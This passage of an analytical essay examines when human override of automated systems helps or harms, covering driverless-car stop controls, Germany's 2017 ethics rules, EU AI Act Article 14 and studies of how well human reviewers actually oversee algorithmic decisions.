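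Since June 2025, NHTSA has been able to change the conditions of an exemption over time. It can start by allowing a small, slow service in one area, then allow more as the technology develops or tighten the terms if safety problems appear. It also grants separate exemptions for research and demonstrations. In August 2025 it gave Zoox, whose taxis have no steering wheel or pedals, the first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles.

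### Why a stop request differs from steering

Passengers in a driverless taxi may be able to request a stop. The driving system then selects where and how to pull over, so even a passenger who is blind, drunk or 12 years old can make the request safely. Someone who grabs a steering wheel, however, takes manual control at once, and a mistake can send the car into another lane.

Suppose the automation makes a dangerous error once in a million trips. With a steering wheel, passengers could prevent half of the resulting crashes, but one wrongful grab in ten would cause a crash. The wheel would break even, causing as many crashes as it prevented, at one wrongful grab in 200,000 trips. A stop request is slower and might prevent only a tenth of the crashes. If one needless request in 10,000 led to a crash, it would break even at one needless request in 1,000 trips, 200 times the rate for the wheel.

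Passengers may ask to stop more often than that because they feel ill or have changed their minds. If they asked on one trip in 100, the requests would add about 0.9 accidents per million trips. The button could still be justified on value-based grounds despite this small extra risk, because passengers have a strong claim not to be kept in a moving car against their will.

Pulling over is not always safe. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A request to pull over would not have helped her, but a control that held the car still might have. An emergency stop on a factory machine works this way, but on a motorway such a control could leave the car stationary in fast traffic. A designer may therefore need to offer one control for pulling over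 and another for stopping in place, or let a remote operator who can see the surroundings choose between them.

### The German ethics commission

In 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, authorities should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Under the sixth, society may be morally obliged to introduce such systems if they would reduce harm. But in the same rule, the commission calls it ethically questionable to force people by law to use fully automated transport, because this could reduce a person to a mere element in a network.

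The commission therefore combines a test of expected harm with a principle of personal choice, which mainly protects the choice of whether to use automation at all. People could have that choice without being able to take control of a driverless taxi, as long as they could still drive their own cars. The commission also wanted software to make abrupt emergency handovers almost unnecessary, so it did not rely on drivers to step in at the last moment.

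Leaving people this choice could lead to many deaths. Suppose Germans drive 700 billion kilometers a year, human drivers cause four deaths per billion kilometers, and automation would cause one. If people drove a fifth of that distance themselves, about 420 more people would die each year than if automation did all the driving. Some of them would be pedestrians and passengers who had not chosen the risk. The commission's fourth rule calls for a balance between personal freedom and the freedom and safety of others, but it sets no threshold for how many deaths would outweigh the freedom to drive.

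The rules forbid cars to choose between people by age or other attributes in an unavoidable accident. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. It also requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes. The supervisor can therefore override the vehicle but does not have to be able to steer it.

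### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or perform safety functions in certain products. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

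These powers apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A recruiter can reasonably take a day to reconsider a rejected application. Software that controls a surgical tool may need to stop within a fraction of a second, and stopping halfway through a cut could be more dangerous than finishing it. A provider can therefore comply while giving very different powers to the person overseeing recruitment and the person overseeing surgery.

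The strictest provision concerns systems that identify people remotely, for instance by face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, only one false match in 100 would get past both. If both tended to be wrong about the same blurred photographs, the share would be closer to one in ten. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although mistakes there can be especially serious for the person identified.

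None of this binds providers yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

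The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of these rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component too, so AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance does not count as one.

Under Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The health and safety aims make it a safety rule, but it also protects things that a count of deaths and injuries leaves out, because fundamental rights in EU law include dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination. Article 14 treats human control as a way to protect these rights, not as a right in itself. So if a reviewer discriminates more than the system does, the aim of protecting rights counts against letting the reviewer override it.

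The aims can also conflict, as in the earlier example of the wheelchair users. Article 14 contains no method for weighing their equal treatment against the extra deaths that the override caused.

### Whether the required oversight works

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Green argued that such rules can make faulty systems look acceptable, and that agencies should have to show that their proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

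Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. They could disregard the advice, as Article 14 requires, but this did not prevent the discrimination. A professional who sees one application at a time can hardly notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds. An auditor with all the decisions could find it more easily, so regular audits may protect people from this kind of error better than an override does.

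A technical standard could require providers to measure how well overseers perform. Software already tests airport security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose a provider hides 50 known errors among 1,000 outputs, and reviewers correct 30 of the errors but wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct outputs. Then h is 60% and f is 2%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 real outputs.

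| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 138 more errors |
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 420 fewer errors |

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 3% of the time. Both systems would meet a standard that required only an override button and a training course. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may be more alert than usual, so a fair test would have to run during normal work.

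### If override were shown to increase harm

Suppose good evidence showed that people's interventions did more harm than they prevented. Each of these laws would leave the designer with different options.

| Law | Required power | What the designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, emergency stop | Stop the machine | Make the stop safer, or omit it if the exception applies |
| Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines | Stop, start or move to safety | Restrict when the supervisor can act, or argue that supervision is not relevant |
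| UN driverless regulation | Take over, if the system relies on a fallback user | Seek approval for a system that needs no fallback user |
| US exemption | None | Omit manual controls if the vehicle is at least as safe overall |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee, and override or stop where appropriate | Narrow the power to override but keep effective oversight |

Such evidence bears most directly on American exemptions, because proof that a steering wheel causes deaths would help a manufacturer show that a car without one is at least as safe. It bears less directly on the machinery rules, under which a manufacturer with proof that workers press a stop button at the wrong moments would still have to fit one unless it met the terms of the exception. This is reasonable for most machines, since a better design can usually deal with the few cases where a needless stop hurts someone.

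Article 14 is harder to apply. A provider could argue that a harmful power to override is neither appropriate nor proportionate, but it would still have to let people oversee the system effectively. It might let a reviewer suspend the whole system after a run of errors but not change individual results. Gaube and colleagues would not call oversight effective if it increased harm, and the aims in Article 14 support that reading. A court could instead read "effectively overseen" to mean that a person must always make the final decision, and the provider would then have to keep the override.

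The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a right to human control. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. An applicant refused a loan by an accurate system could insist on human intervention even if human reviewers made more mistakes. This right is easier to defend than a driver's right to take the wheel on a crowded road, because the applicant chooses whether to ask and bears much of the risk of a worse decision.
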